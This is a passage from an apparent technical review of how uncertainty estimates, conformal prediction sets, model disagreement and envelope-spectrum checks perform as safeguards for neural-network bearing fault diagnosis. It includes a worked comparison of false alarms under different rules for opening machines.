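| Four networks of two designs | 97.5% | 10.3% |

The mixed ensemble's result is impressive, but the ensemble would send about 103,000 of every million recordings from known conditions to a person for review. A higher threshold cut this rate to 1.8 percent and still caught 89.1 percent of the unknown class, but Jalayer and colleagues set that threshold using examples of the unknown class, which an operator by definition does not have. The windows also overlapped and were split at random. Because each unknown class came from recordings absent from training, the ensemble may have reacted to an unfamiliar recording rather than an unfamiliar fault. In that case, it would also flag a newly installed healthy bearing.

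When operating conditions change, a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its diagnosis is correct. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues tested models at 1,000 revolutions per minute, a speed absent from the training data, and kept only the half of the windows with the lowest entropy. Accuracy rose from 40.6 to only 55.8 percent. When they gave CWRU recordings to models trained on the Jiangnan data, the entropy-based measures of uncertainty fell, even though the recordings came from a different machine.

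Disagreement between two models did react correctly. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues trained one model on statistics of the readings over time and another on features of the spectrum. The two chose the same class for 53 percent of the Jiangnan test windows, but for only 3 percent of the CWRU windows. These models are logistic regressions, not CNNs, and the researchers call this part of their work less scrutinised. Still, the result suggests that disagreement between models with different inputs is a better warning sign than the confidence of either.

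*UBMF* (2025) reports five diagnostic tasks on which accuracy was below 70 percent before filtering. With a target of 70 percent, accuracy on the accepted recordings was between 68.0 and 75.2 percent. The filter roughly met its target, but the accepted diagnoses were still wrong about a quarter to a third of the time, which is too often to justify removing an engine. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) instead rejects a recording as unknown if its features lie too far from the centre of the nearest class, or almost as close to the centre of the second-nearest. These distances are measured between the network's own features, so the method will accept an unfamiliar fault if its features lie close to those of a known class.

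Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee. Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, take $N$ calibration recordings with known faults and calculate for each how badly its true class fits, $s_i=1-p_{true}$. For a new recording, they calculate the same quantity $S(y)$ for every possible class $y$, and then

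$$p(y)=\frac{\#\{i:s_i>S(y)\}+1}{N+1}.$$

The output is the set of all classes with $p(y)$ above a chosen risk. With a risk of 0.1, this set contains the true class at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the network is, provided the new recording is like the calibration recordings.

One study trained five networks on CWRU data and tested them on data from a rig at Southeast University in China, then did the reverse. Accuracy over four classes was 24 to 36 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. The prediction sets still included the true class as often as guaranteed, but only because they contained on average 3.0 to 3.8 of the four classes. An engineer learns almost nothing from a message that the bearing is healthy or has one of two or three kinds of damage.

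Mei and colleagues also state that their method limits false alarms to the chosen risk, but this does not follow, because their procedure reports "faulty" whenever the set contains any fault class, even if it also contains "healthy". Any set with two or more of these four classes contains a fault class, so healthy bearings would raise alarms most of the time. The calibration also used recordings from the new rig with known faults, and an operator of a new engine type would not have such recordings.

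Without such recordings, the guarantee no longer holds. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks into the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer, dropped by between under 1 percent and over 70 percent, depending on the task. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but gave little indication of which would fail badly.

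### Confirming an alarm by other means

A simpler check is to run envelope analysis alongside the network. *A Spectral Interpretable Bearing Fault Diagnosis Framework Powered by Large Language Models* (Bao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this with one-second windows. A CNN classifies the normalised signal, while ordinary signal processing separately calculates the envelope spectrum and the theoretical fault frequencies. One second of the Paderborn outer-race fault contains 76 impacts instead of one, and the spectrum can separate frequencies 1 Hz apart. The check uses the same sensor as the network but none of its learned features. However, a language model then combines everything into a final diagnosis, which makes the check less independent. A fixed rule that reports any disagreement to the engineer would keep it independent.

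It matters a great deal how an operator combines the network's result with that of the physical check. Suppose, as before, that 100 of a million recordings come from faulty machines, and that a network catches 99 percent of these and falsely flags 1 percent of the healthy recordings. Suppose also that automatic envelope analysis catches 90 percent of the faulty recordings and falsely flags 5 percent of the healthy ones, and that the two methods' errors are independent, which is optimistic.

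| Rule for opening the machine | Faults found | Healthy machines opened |
|---|---|---|
| Network raises an alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| Both raise an alarm | 89 | 500 |
| Either raises an alarm | Nearly all 100 | About 59,500 |

Requiring both removes 95 percent of the false alarms, but ten more faults go undetected. An engineer should therefore open machines with confirmed alarms first, and follow up an unconfirmed alarm with another recording or a cheaper inspection instead of dismissing it.

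The envelope-spectrum check works best for faults with regular impacts, most of which a monitoring system can find without a neural network. The network would add the most by detecting faults that envelope analysis misses, but the envelope spectrum cannot confirm those diagnoses. The Diagnostic Evidence Network has the same limitation, because when damage has no characteristic frequency, there is nothing to compare the network's output with.

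Physical inspection avoids this limitation because measuring a worn part, as mechanics did on the H225 after its vibration alert, does not depend on the network or the sensor. Each inspection also adds a case with a known answer. But, as with EASA's proposed exemption, inspecting only after alarms leaves missed faults unexamined. Scheduled overhauls can fill part of this gap if mechanics record the condition of every bearing they remove and compare it with the network's last diagnosis, so that they also learn how often a "healthy" diagnosis was wrong.
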